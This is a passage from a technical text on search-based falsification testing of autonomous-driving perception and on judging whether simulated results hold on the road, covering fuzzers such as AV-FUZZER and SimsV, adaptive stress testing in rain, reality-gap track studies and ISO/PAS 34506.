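The search first moves in the wrong direction, to 0°, where the vehicle stops with 4 metres to spare. It then tests 20° and gets a near miss. The prediction at 15° is now lower than at 25°, but 15° lies between two tested heights, so little uncertainty remains there. The rule therefore selects 25°. This fifth simulation gives −0.4 metres, which is a counterexample, and the run ends.

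With one parameter, Bayesian optimisation gains almost nothing, because sweeping upwards from 0° in 5-degree steps would have reached 25° on the sixth run. With five parameters at eleven levels each, a full sweep takes 161,051 runs, while Bayesian optimisation often needs only a few hundred if the score is smooth. If the score isn't smooth, the assumed correlation between nearby points misleads the search. In this example, a failure only one degree wide at 12° would be very hard to find, because the surrogate has little uncertainty about angles close to 10°, which has already been tested.

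### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of tests from a probability distribution over the parameters, keeps the tests with the lowest robustness values (the "elite" set $E$), and refits the distribution to them. With a normal distribution, refitting just means taking the elite tests' average and spread:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E} x, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E} (x - \mu_{\text{new}})^2$$

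The next batch comes from the new distribution. The tests in a batch don't depend on one another, so a hundred computers can run a hundred of them at once. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't allow this.

In the sun example, suppose the starting distribution has mean 25° and standard deviation 15°, and the first batch is 0°, 10°, 20° and 40°, with values of 4, 2, 0.5 and 7 metres. The best two are 10° and 20°, so the new distribution has mean 15° and standard deviation 5°. The search has narrowed too early, because 25° is now two standard deviations above the mean and only about 2% of the next draws will reach it. One remedy is to move only halfway to the new distribution. The mean is then 20° and the standard deviation 10°, so 31% of the draws are at 25° or above. Larger batches also help, and in practice nobody would use only four tests.

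A single normal distribution has one peak, so if the network fails both at 5° with the car on the left and at 45° with the car on the right, the method will usually converge on only one of the two.

### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of scenes, scores each one, and discards most of the poor ones. It makes new scenes by changing one scene at random (mutation) or by swapping parts between two (crossover). Fuzzing is the older software-testing practice of feeding a program mutated inputs until it fails, and most fuzzers for driving systems are now evolutionary searches. These searches don't assume that scores vary smoothly with the scene parameters, and they can handle changes that have no numerical scale, such as adding a cyclist.

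In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues searched for manoeuvres by other vehicles that make Baidu's Apollo crash. They scored each scene by taking the distance the ego vehicle can still travel without a collision and subtracting the distance it needs to stop. When the algorithm finds a scene with a low score, it pauses the main search and tries many small variations of that scene. When the score stops improving, it generates 1,000 random scenes and restarts from those least like anything it has already run. Each method they compared ran for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten in a simulated city, at 3.6 minutes per simulation.

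| Method | Safety violations, motorway | Safety violations, city |
|---|---|---|
| AV-FUZZER | 5 | 8 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 |

Ten hours at that pace is only about 170 simulations, and chance could explain a difference like five against three. The difference from random testing is more convincing. The study varied the traffic but not the light, the weather or the appearance of the other vehicles, so it tested the planner more than the perception system.

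For perception, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) built a fuzzer called SimsV in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. SimsV takes a scene from a queue and applies one of six changes, such as adding an object, moving one by a metre or turning one by 90 degrees. It then runs Apollo 7.0 on the new scene for five seconds. If the new scene scores better than the old one, it replaces the old one in the queue.

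Pham and colleagues tried two scores. The first is the average number of objects that Apollo misses. The second is the number of neurons in Apollo's networks that the new scene activates and the old one didn't, on the theory that untested behaviour lies in the unused parts of a network. They found that pursuing the second score did not lead to more missed objects. Over 300 scenes, the share of activated neurons in the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83%.

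With camera and lidar combined, the median recall over 300 rounds was 0.6, so Apollo missed at least four objects in ten in half of the rounds. The paper incorrectly gives this as at least six in ten. In the median round, Apollo detected pedestrians in 30% of frames and cars in 80%.

The team then let the most worrying scenes run for up to 45 seconds. In 11 of 1,200 rounds, the vehicle had a collision, stopped for a nonexistent object, or ended up in the wrong lane. Before one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames for four seconds, then in every frame for the last half second, when it could no longer stop. In another, it hit a deer that it had never detected. When a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer, there was no collision. SimsV can also run without a score to guide it, but the study did not compare guided and unguided runs, so it is unknown whether purely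 random changes would have done as well.

*SimADFuzz* (2024) uses a model to predict which candidate scenes will lead to a violation, simulates the promising ones, and mutates scenes to bring vehicles closer together. In three hours it found 24 distinct violations, compared with 14 when both selection and mutation were random. *FuzzSense* (2025) instead alters the sensor data, changing a patch of lidar points in every frame. When the patch lay on or near the planned path, the perception software reported an obstacle there. This is a weakness in the filtering, but a tester would still have to find out whether dust, spray or a faulty sensor could produce such a patch.

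### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures occur only after a sequence of disturbances. For example, rain may hide a few lidar points in one sweep and others in the next, until the tracking software loses track of another car. Adaptive stress testing treats the search for such sequences as a series of decisions. At each time step, an agent picks a disturbance. Through reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from a reward to pick sequences that end in a failure. Because many sequences cause failures, including unrealistic ones in which rain hides the whole car, the method looks for the most likely one.

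Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to lidar perception, with this reward:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the perception system, $a$ the disturbance and $p(a)$ its probability. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no step adds to the total reward, and less likely disturbances reduce it more. The penalty $\alpha$ for finding no failure is large enough that even an unlikely failure earns a higher total reward. If the disturbances are independent, the sum of their log probabilities is the logarithm of their joint probability, so the most probable failing sequence earns the highest total reward. For example, three disturbances with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability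 of 0.001 and a reward of −6.9. One with probability 0.01 followed by two with probability 0.5 each has a joint probability of 0.0025 and a higher reward of −6.0, despite the rare first step.

Delecki and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. The search tries a first disturbance, simulates the rest of the run, records the total reward, and returns more often to the branches that scored well. They began with a single car turning left, where each lidar point on the car had a 0.1 probability of vanishing, so every additional missing point made a sequence nine times less likely. The search caused a failure by removing 15 points at one time step. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction. Another method, which deletes the points that the detector relies on most,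 removed 112 points.

The main experiment used 123 recorded scenes from nuScenes, all in clear weather, and added simulated rain with a physics-based model. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or placing it more than 2 metres off. A prediction failure meant that all of the system's top five predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Because a lost track ends the run before a prediction can go wrong, a second version of the experiment counted only prediction failures. The table gives the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

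| Conditions | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rain of 20 to 40 mm/h | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| Rain of 5 to 15 mm/h | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, prediction failures only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The two methods had the same number of attempts per scene, up to 2,000, but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes and random search took 60. With equal time, random search might have closed part of the gap in the milder rain, but hardly any of it in the heavy rain. The rival method found tracking failures in 69.1% of scenes by removing a share of the vehicle's points that real rain is unlikely to remove.

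"Most likely" here means most likely according to the rain model, assuming each time step is independent of the last. Spray from a lorry or dirt on the sensor lasts for many steps, so the method would greatly underestimate the probability of a long run of such disturbances. For a system limited to 2.5 mm/h of rain, like the example from ISO 34503, every failure in this table is outside the ODD.

### Scenes from language models, and tests that needn't run

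All of these methods search a predefined set of parameters, so they will not test flashing lights unless somebody has put them on the list. A language model can suggest things that nobody listed. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model reads the requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, then writes scenes in a structured text format. A second model critiques each scene against criteria for the domain, and the first revises it. After simulation, the program prompts for either scenes similar to the ones that caused trouble or something new.

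The whole loop runs on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more hazards than baseline methods in tests where a robot navigates scenes made up of obstacles, waypoints and goals. Testing a camera in low sun is a different problem, and the simulator must still be able to render whatever the model generates. The critic may also miss the same problems as the first model. For now, it seems safest to use a language model to extend the list of parameters and a numerical search to explore the list.

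Teams can also save money by predicting test outcomes and skipping tests that are unlikely to reveal a failure. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated car would leave its lane, using 6,122 tests from a set of more than 32,000. The classifiers worked best when they combined features of the road with features of the drive, such as how much the steering varied. However, the drive's features are available only after a test has been run, so predictions for a new test must rely on the road's features alone. Classifiers that use both could still help a team decide which old tests to repeat on new software.

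They also balanced their sample so that half of the tests were failures, compared with just under a tenth in the full set. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of failing tests and 90% of passing tests, then 90% of the tests it flags in the balanced sample will be failures, but only about half of those it flags in the full set will be. Simulating only the flagged tests would still cut the number of simulations by more than 80%, but it would miss one failure in ten.

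### Choosing a method

The limits in this table are rules of thumb.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Slow simulations, a budget of tens or hundreds of runs, a smooth score, up to about 20 parameters | Overlooks narrow failures |
| Cross-entropy method | Thousands of runs in parallel, dozens of numerical parameters | Settles on one failure region |
| Evolutionary search | Scenes with categories and changing numbers of objects, a rough score, a need for varied failures | Takes many runs and has many settings to tune |
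| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances that unfold over time | Needs a believable probability for each disturbance |

For the stopped-car scenario, which varies distance, lateral position and sun height, a reasonable plan is to test a few hundred Halton points and then run Bayesian optimisation around the near misses. A city junction with a varying number of pedestrians calls for evolutionary search. Published rankings of search methods are of limited help because they depend on the problem and on who did the tuning. Adaptive stress testing clearly beat random search on lidar in heavy rain, but came well behind a genetic algorithm when Li and colleagues used it as the baseline for their own method. A team should therefore also run random or Halton sampling on its own problem, with the same budget as its chosen method. If the chosen method doesn't find more failures, its score is probably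 a poor guide to where failures are.

### When a search goes wrong

The most common problem is that the search keeps finding the same failure. Once a sun angle of 25° has caused a crash, the algorithm is likely to test nearby values such as 24.9° and 25.1°. A team can detect this by plotting the counterexamples and checking whether they cluster. Li and colleagues ran their search for a total of 200 hours and found 59 violations, which they sorted by cause into five types. All five had appeared in the first 20 hours, so reporting "59 failures" would have exaggerated how much the team had learnt. There may also be other types of failure that this search can't reach.

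Besides restarting far away, as AV-FUZZER does, a tester can add a penalty near each known counterexample $c_i$:

$$\rho'(x) = \rho(x) + \sum_i A\,e^{-\lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 / w^2}$$

The penalty's height $A$ has to be large enough to keep the search from returning to the old failure, and its width $w$ sets how different the parameters of a new failure have to be. If the penalty is too wide, the search will miss a second failure close to the first. Distance between parameters is only a proxy for a difference in cause, so someone still has to look at the runs to judge whether two failures have different causes.

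A search may also find a defect in the simulator, because a glitch that makes the stopped car vanish for ten frames lowers the robustness value just as a missed detection would. Typical signs are a value that jumps for no visible reason and a failure that disappears at a different frame rate. Pham and colleagues risked causing false failures themselves, because recording neuron activity slowed Apollo so much that it would have dropped camera and lidar frames. They therefore ran the simulator at a fifth of normal speed. For the failures they reported, they also compared the sensor data when it left the simulator, when it passed to Apollo and when the perception software received it. These checks show that the simulator worked as intended, but not that its images resemble real ones.

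A search can also produce scenes in which even a careful driver could not avoid a collision. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the only requirement is "do not collide" and the search controls the other road users, it will steer them into the ego vehicle. Their own pedestrian scenario may contain some cases like this. When the pedestrian was directly ahead, the ego vehicle was 1.4 seconds away at its current speed, which ranged from 10 to 30 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/16$, and the vehicle has $1.4v$ available, so it can stop in time only from 22 m/s or less. Above that speed, it has to react while the pedestrian is still stepping out, or rely on the pedestrian getting clear.

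Rerunning a scene with the true object list, which separates perception faults from planner faults, also identifies unavoidable crashes, provided the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Li and colleagues addressed the problem in the requirement itself, counting a crash only if the ego vehicle had followed too closely or failed to give way. The third requirement in the pedestrian study serves a similar purpose by counting a crash only if a detection or position error occurred shortly before it. This shows only that the error came before the crash, so an unavoidable crash that follows a brief missed detection still counts.

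### Why the share of failing tests is not a failure rate

Suppose the vehicle fails whenever the sun is between 24° and 26°, and the sun is there in 4% of real approaches, so the failure rate for this cause is 4%. In the Bayesian search above, the vehicle failed in one run out of five, or 20%. If the search continues for another 15 runs, all within half a degree of 25°, the vehicle will have failed in 16 runs out of 20, or 80%, even though nothing about it has changed.

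The failure rate weights each situation $x$ by how often it occurs on the road, $p(x)$. The share of failing tests weights it by how often the search tests it, $q(x)$:

$$\text{share of failing tests} \approx \int \mathbb{1}\{\rho(x)<0\}\,q(x)\,dx$$

and the whole point of a directed search is to make $q$ large where the vehicle fails. The 11 bad outcomes in 1,200 SimsV rounds are no more a crash rate than the 67 collisions in 195 covering-array tests. Delecki and colleagues even label their 51.2% a "failure rate", but it is the share of scenes in which up to 2,000 attempts produced at least one failure. More attempts would have raised it.

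Adaptive stress testing does not give a failure rate either. It assigns a probability to its worst sequence of disturbances, whereas the failure rate is the total probability of all sequences that fail. When a search draws its tests from a known distribution $q$, as the cross-entropy method does, importance sampling can correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$. Bayesian optimisation in the form described above picks each test by a fixed rule, so there is no $q$ to correct for, and estimating a failure rate requires a separate set of tests.

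## Deciding whether a simulated result holds on the road

If a search algorithm finds that the vehicle hits the stopped car whenever the simulated sun is near 25°, the network may have a weakness, or the simulator may draw the reflection in the rear window too brightly. The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the matching real situation. It can cause false passes as well as false failures, and false passes are more dangerous because testers are less likely to investigate them.

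### False alarms and false passes

If the vehicle fails only in simulation, engineers lose time and may retrain the network to fix a problem it doesn't have. If it passes only in simulation, the real failure goes unfixed, and the team counts the run as evidence of safety. To measure both errors, a team has to repeat simulated tests with a real vehicle, including tests that the vehicle passed in simulation.

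Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and built a copy of it in the LGSVL driving simulator. In their scenario, a car running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They wrote it in Scenic with three parameters: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre of the car.)

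About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose seven tests for the track: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes far from any failure. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the team ran each test two to five times.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 runs | 3 runs (false alarms) |
| **Safe in simulation** | 1 run (false pass) | 14 runs |

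The simulator clearly had some predictive value. If its results had no connection with the track, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. (That treats the 23 runs as independent, which repeated runs of seven tests are not quite.)

The bottom row is harder to interpret. The false pass came from one of the three tests chosen because they were close to a failure. All five runs of the two "robustly safe" tests were safe, but one run cleared the limit by only 29 centimetres, compared with almost 3 metres in simulation. Even if 45% of such runs were unsafe, five safe runs in a row would still happen one time in twenty. Because simulated passes are so common, even a low rate of false passes could mean many missed failures. If 2% of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were false, about 25 real failures would be missed, while the 26 or so simulated failures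 would include about 16 real ones at the rate in the table.

The study is also weaker evidence about perception than about planning. Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs and attributed four to the planner, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go. Only one was a perception failure, in which Apollo lost track of the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. Apollo's perception used lidar in these tests, so the results show very little about whether simulated camera images can be trusted.

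### How much of the gap comes from the simulator

Track tests have errors of their own. The dummy's motor had no automatic trigger, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand. The dummy moved at a walking speed of 1 m/s, so releasing it half a second late would put it half a metre from where it should be. In five runs of one test, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. A single track run therefore isn't enough to tell whether a simulated result was right.

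To separate the simulator's errors from the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four recorded runs again, five times each, using the actual timings, and compared the simulated paths with the real ones. Averaged over the whole path, the real and simulated drives differed by 0.9 to 1.4, while repeated simulations of the same test differed by only 0.2 to 0.4. The units mix metres and seconds because a car can be in the wrong place or late. At the worst moment, the real and simulated drives were 5 to 11 apart. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick useful track tests but not to support guarantees about the real car.

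This kind of check takes a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. They also left out a group of simulated failures with late-starting pedestrians because the equipment could not easily reproduce them. To check perception alone, a team can compare many more cases by recording real images and reproducing them in the simulator, but how well that works depends on how the simulator generates its images.

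### Game engines, reconstructions and world models

A game engine such as the one behind CARLA computes each picture from 3D models, materials and lights. Neural reconstruction fits a 3D model to a recording of a real drive, so a computer can render views that no camera recorded. A generative world model is a network trained on large amounts of video that produces new video from instructions. The three differ in how freely a tester can vary the stopped-car scene.

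| | Game engine | Neural reconstruction | Generative world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Any value, exactly | Easy along the recorded path | Any value, but the tester must check the result |
| Lateral position | Any value, exactly | Worse the farther the view moves from the recorded path | Any value, but the tester must check the result |
| Lighting | Any sun position | Mostly fixed by the recording | Easy to request, but other things may change too |
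| Where the picture degrades | Materials, textures and sensor noise, throughout | Views and surfaces that the cameras never recorded | Geometry, rare objects and long runs |

Precise control is the main reason to use a game engine. *GeoV2V* (2026) used CARLA to film the same moving traffic in varied weather from several parallel positions up to 4 metres apart. The paper describes collecting such matched videos on real roads as impractical.

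The weakness of testing in simulation is that the images are not fully realistic. *NeuralSRender* (2026) trained the YOLOv8 detector on CARLA images and tested it on real photographs, where it scored 35.1 on AP50. (This is average precision, out of 100, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.) The score rose to 40.6 when a diffusion model first made the CARLA images look more like photographs. A version of the diffusion model that received only the depth of each pixel lowered the score to 30.9, so attempts to add realism can also do harm. The experiment measured how useful the images are for training, so it is indirect evidence about testing, which depends on whether a trained network makes the same mistakes on simulated and real images.

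Some movements are easier to simulate in a reconstruction than others. Driving the camera along its recorded path towards the stopped car is easy. If the tester moves the car half a metre to the left, the software has to fill in the road that the car used to hide. If the tester moves the camera sideways, everything in the picture changes. *VisionNVS* (2026) points out that no photograph exists from the new position to correct such views against during training.

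Ni, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Para-Lane*, took such photographs by driving each of 25 stretches of road three times, once per lane. They reconstructed each stretch from some lanes and compared the rendered views with real photographs from another. They measured the difference with PSNR, a logarithmic score for pixel error. The last column gives the approximate equivalent error as a share of the full brightness range. The figures are for 3D Gaussian splatting, a popular method that represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs.

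| Lanes used for the reconstruction | Lane rendered | PSNR (dB) | Approximate pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | The same lane | 22.99 | 7% |
| One lane | The next lane | 17.05 | 14% |
| One lane | Two lanes over | 16.26 | 15% |
| Two lanes, both on the same side | The next lane | 17.85 | 13% |
| Two lanes, one on each side | The lane between them | 18.74 | 12% |

Moving over by one lane doubled the error, and moving a second lane added little more. All five methods lost quality in the same order, which is why Ni and colleagues advise recording several passes of a road before reconstructing it. Some of the drop came from slight changes in light between passes and imperfect alignment of the recordings, rather than from the reconstruction itself. The team also drove only on clear, sunny days and masked out moving traffic, so the results don't cover rain, darkness or other moving vehicles.

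Pixel error only roughly predicts how a detector will perform on an image. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) tested detection directly because the usual image scores often miss small distortions of shape that matter to a detector. They rendered German streets from viewpoints shifted sideways by 1, 2 and 3 metres, then used a map with the exact position of every traffic sign to count how many signs a detector could still find. ReconDrive, a reconstruction model, preserved the signs much better than AnyView, which generates video by diffusion. *SymDrive* (2025) compared eight methods at a 3-metre shift by measuring how well detected vehicles overlapped their expected positions. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

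Lighting is the main limitation for the stopped car. A basic reconstruction stores the colours the camera recorded, including shadows, so lowering the sun from 50° to 5° means removing the old shadows and computing new ones. A team that needs to vary the sun's height will usually do better with a game engine, or with several recordings from different times of day. Recordings may become easier to get. *Dash2Sim* (2026) builds driving simulations from ordinary dashcam videos and suggests that such footage may eventually be good enough for realistic sensor simulation.

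World models remove most of these restrictions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes generating 45-second videos for seven cameras at once, and a closed-loop set-up in which Xiaomi's driving software receives the generated images. A tester can ask in words for a low sun or a wet road, but it is hard to know whether the model has changed anything else. If the stopped car also moves two metres closer when the sun goes down, the tester will wrongly attribute the effect of the shorter distance to the light.

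The usual scores, FID and its video counterpart FVD, don't detect this because they compare the statistics of many generated images or videos with those of many real ones. A model can therefore score well even if it never places the car where the tester specified. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) warns that convincing video can violate physical constraints, show no response to the vehicle's actions or fail in closed-loop use. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists a benchmark whose main finding is that visual quality is not the same as success at a task. Better checks are beginning to appear. *VehDyn* (2026) mentions What-If World, a benchmark that changes one physical variable in the instruction and tests whether the video changes correctly.

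*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked a world model in two ways before using it to test a planner. First, a human driver's recorded path completed all 90 test events in the generated world, so the simulator wasn't making them impossible. The researchers then passed real camera frames through the simulation and ran the planner on both the original and processed frames. Its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

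Those are good figures, but they come from frames that a real camera recorded, and closed-loop testing matters most when the vehicle leaves the recorded path. The remaining 1% could also matter a lot if the disagreements cluster just before a stop. The other road users in this simulation follow their recorded paths. The planner replans every 0.53 seconds, in which time a vehicle at 48 km/h covers 7 metres.

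### Four levels of fidelity

These studies use different measures to judge simulated images, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another. A tester can compare a real photograph of the stopped car with its simulated copy in four ways.

| Level | What the tester compares | What a good match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The pixels, or the general look of the images | A small distortion that makes the detector miss the car |
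| Detector output | Whether the network finds the car, and where | The network may find it for different reasons |
| Internal features | The numbers inside the network partway through its computation | Which of those numbers affected the answer |
| Evidence | The parts of the image that the answer depended on | Differences over time, or in the planner |

When a test varies parameters, it matters whether the network relies on the same evidence in simulated and real images. Suppose a game engine draws the same dark patch under every car, and the network has learned to recognise simulated cars by that patch but real cars by their rear lights. At noon it finds the car in both kinds of image, so comparing outputs would not predict how it fails under other conditions. When the tester lowers the simulated sun, the patch disappears and the network misses the car, although a real car's lights would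 still be visible. Mud on the rear lights would have the opposite effect, and the network would find the simulated car but miss the real one.

The planner can add to the gap between simulated and real results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving model, trained only on real data, on rendered views. The accuracy of the model's map of its surroundings changed little between two sets of rendered views, but its driving score fell more. The paper attributes this to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations and judges the rendering good enough for its purpose.

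### The mechanism-parity study

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, asked whether agreement between outputs implies agreement between evidence. They used 96 pairs of matching scenes from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some of those drives in which the virtual camera follows the real one frame by frame.

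The researchers trained ten versions of an image generator to produce pictures in the style of Virtual KITTI, rather than testing the Virtual KITTI images directly. Each version worked from a map labelling each region as road, car, sky and so on. The baseline version learnt only to reproduce the target images. The other nine also had to make a perception network respond to the generated picture as it did to the real one, by matching the network's output, its evidence, or its evidence sorted by type of object.

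Three networks with fixed weights then processed the real and generated pictures. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the area where the vehicle can drive, and one marks lane lines. None of these outputs identifies other vehicles, so the study doesn't directly cover the stopped-car case.

To find the evidence behind an answer, the researchers looked for a small change to the picture that would alter the answer. If slightly fading a lane line changes the steering angle, the network was relying on that lane line. For a picture $x$, the program searches for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

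$$\big(s(x') - s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w\,\overline{|x' - x|} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

where $s$ reduces the network's output to a single number, such as the steering angle, and $s_{\text{target}}$ differs by 0.1 from the original answer. The second term is the average change per pixel, so it keeps the alteration small. The third penalises speckle. The program takes 60 or 80 steps and, among the altered pictures that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keeps the one that differs least from the original.

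The evidence map $M$ records how much each part of the picture changed, averaged over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The distance between the real and generated pictures' maps is the mean squared difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_{\text{real},p} - M_{\text{gen},p}\big)^2$$

On a four-cell grid, a real map of (0.04, 0.02, 0, 0) and a generated map of (0, 0.02, 0.04, 0) contain the same total change, but most of it is in a different part of the picture. The distance between them is (0.0016 + 0 + 0.0016 + 0) / 4 = 0.0008.

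If matching outputs meant matching evidence, pairs with higher output agreement would have smaller distances, and the rank correlation between agreement and distance would be close to −1. The table gives the actual correlations, including those for 60 more pairs from two other scenes. The last column shows how well the distances agreed with those from a second, simpler method of finding the evidence.

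| Network | Correlation, 96 pairs (95% interval) | Correlation, 60 further pairs | Agreement between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The correlations are all weak, and the one for steering has the wrong sign. A standard measure of visual similarity and a comparison of the networks' internal features were also poor predictors of the evidence distance. One of the ten generators produced visibly failed images, with the largest pixel error, yet led to the best agreement on the drivable area.

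Safaei and colleagues also tested whether their measure can detect a network that gives the right output for the wrong reason. They trained one copy of the steering network to steer by a small patch added to a corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies' outputs matched the original network's equally well. The patch-reading copy's evidence map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original network's map as the road-using copy's map was. For steering, the measure therefore responds to a real difference that does not show in the outputs. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

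There are two reasons to be careful with the main result. First, the generated pictures were poor substitutes. On scales where 1 means identical outputs, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. A tester wants to know whether the evidence matches when the outputs match closely, and most of these outputs did not match closely. Second, the measurement is uncertain, because the two ways of finding the evidence hardly agreed for steering and lane lines, and an unreliable measure will correlate weakly with almost anything. The drivable-area result is the most trustworthy of the three, and its correlation was still only −0.14.

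The study also reports 426 cases out of 2,880 (14.8%) in which the picture and the output looked comparatively good but the evidence had shifted. "Good" and "shifted" are relative rankings within the benchmark, so 13.5% of cases would qualify even if the rankings were unrelated. These labels are useful for choosing cases to inspect, but the 14.8% figure isn't an estimate of how often simulation gives misleading results.

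None of the nine guided versions of the generators, which were trained to match the evidence, had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the baseline for any of the networks, though 96 pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit. An earlier paper from largely the same team reported an improvement with a lighter form of adjustment. Both the adjustment and the test conditions changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

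The paper is a preprint submitted to an IEEE journal. Its authors limit their claims to single-camera still images, this one benchmark, these ten generators and these three networks, and make no claim about video, other sensors or planning. They recommend the method as a screen. A large evidence distance is a reason to distrust a simulated result and examine it further, while a small one removes only one of several reasons for doubt. The screen takes about one second per picture for each network, so adding it to other checks requires little computing time.

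### Mapping where the simulator is valid

The gap between simulation and reality depends on the conditions, so a single verdict that a simulator is "realistic" isn't much use. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests of a small-scale vehicle in a mixed-reality set-up, which combines real driving with virtual objects. When objects were in the centre of the camera's view, the overlap between virtual and real stayed above 0.73 at distances from 40 to 120 centimetres. When they were off to one side, it fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.42 at 120, a drop that a check using only centred objects would have missed.

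For the stopped car, a team can begin by parking a real car on a test track and driving towards it at different times of day, with the parked car in several lateral positions and the road both dry and wet. The team measures the distance, position and sun height and enters those values into the simulator instead of the planned ones, as Fremont and colleagues did with their timings. The same version of the network then processes the real and simulated images. The team also needs to repeat each real approach to find out how much the real results vary. If the car first appears on the object list at between 60 and 66 metres in identical real approaches, a simulated result of 63 metres is as good a match as the team can expect.

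The team then compares errors across the range of each parameter. The figures below, invented for illustration, give the distance at which the network first lists the car on a dry road, where the requirement is 51 metres.

| Sun height | Real | Simulated | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° to 50° | 66 m | 68 m | +2 m |
| 20° to 35° | 63 m | 66 m | +3 m |
| 10° to 20° | 57 m | 61 m | +4 m |
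| 0° to 10° | 44 m | 62 m | +18 m |

The simulator is too optimistic everywhere, by about 7 metres on average, but the error is larger below 10° than above it. Above 10°, the error never exceeds 4 metres, so the team can raise the pass mark in simulation from 51 to 55 metres and use the results. A cautious team would add a further margin for the variation between real runs. Below 10°, the car passes comfortably in simulation but fails in reality. No sensible margin would correct for this, so the valid range ends at 10°.

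Each row of the table should cover several lateral positions and both road surfaces, since glare from a wet road may make simulated and real results differ even where they agree on a dry one. The pairs should include clear passes as well as failures and near misses, because a team that takes only its simulated failures to the track can count false alarms but can't find cases that pass in simulation and fail on the track. Speed should be on the list too, since a simulator such as CARLA may leave out motion blur.

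The team should record the valid range along with the simulator version, the camera and the network version, because a retrained network may be sensitive to a difference that did not affect its predecessor. Outside that range, a simulated pass supports no claim. A simulated failure there can still give the team an idea for a real test, so a world model's stranger scenes are useful even when nobody has validated them. If a scene is too dangerous to stage with a person, the team can use a dummy, but it must also show that the network responds to the dummy as it would to a person.

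### ISO/PAS 34506

Until recently, each developer and regulator had to decide for itself what made a simulator trustworthy. In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO, 2026). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. A virtual test environment is the simulator together with its sensor, vehicle and traffic models. The draft's scope covered open-loop and closed-loop testing, with either a model of the driving system or its actual software connected to the simulator.

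Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (2026) reports that the standard qualifies a simulation environment at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, also an author of the mechanism-parity study, led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada.

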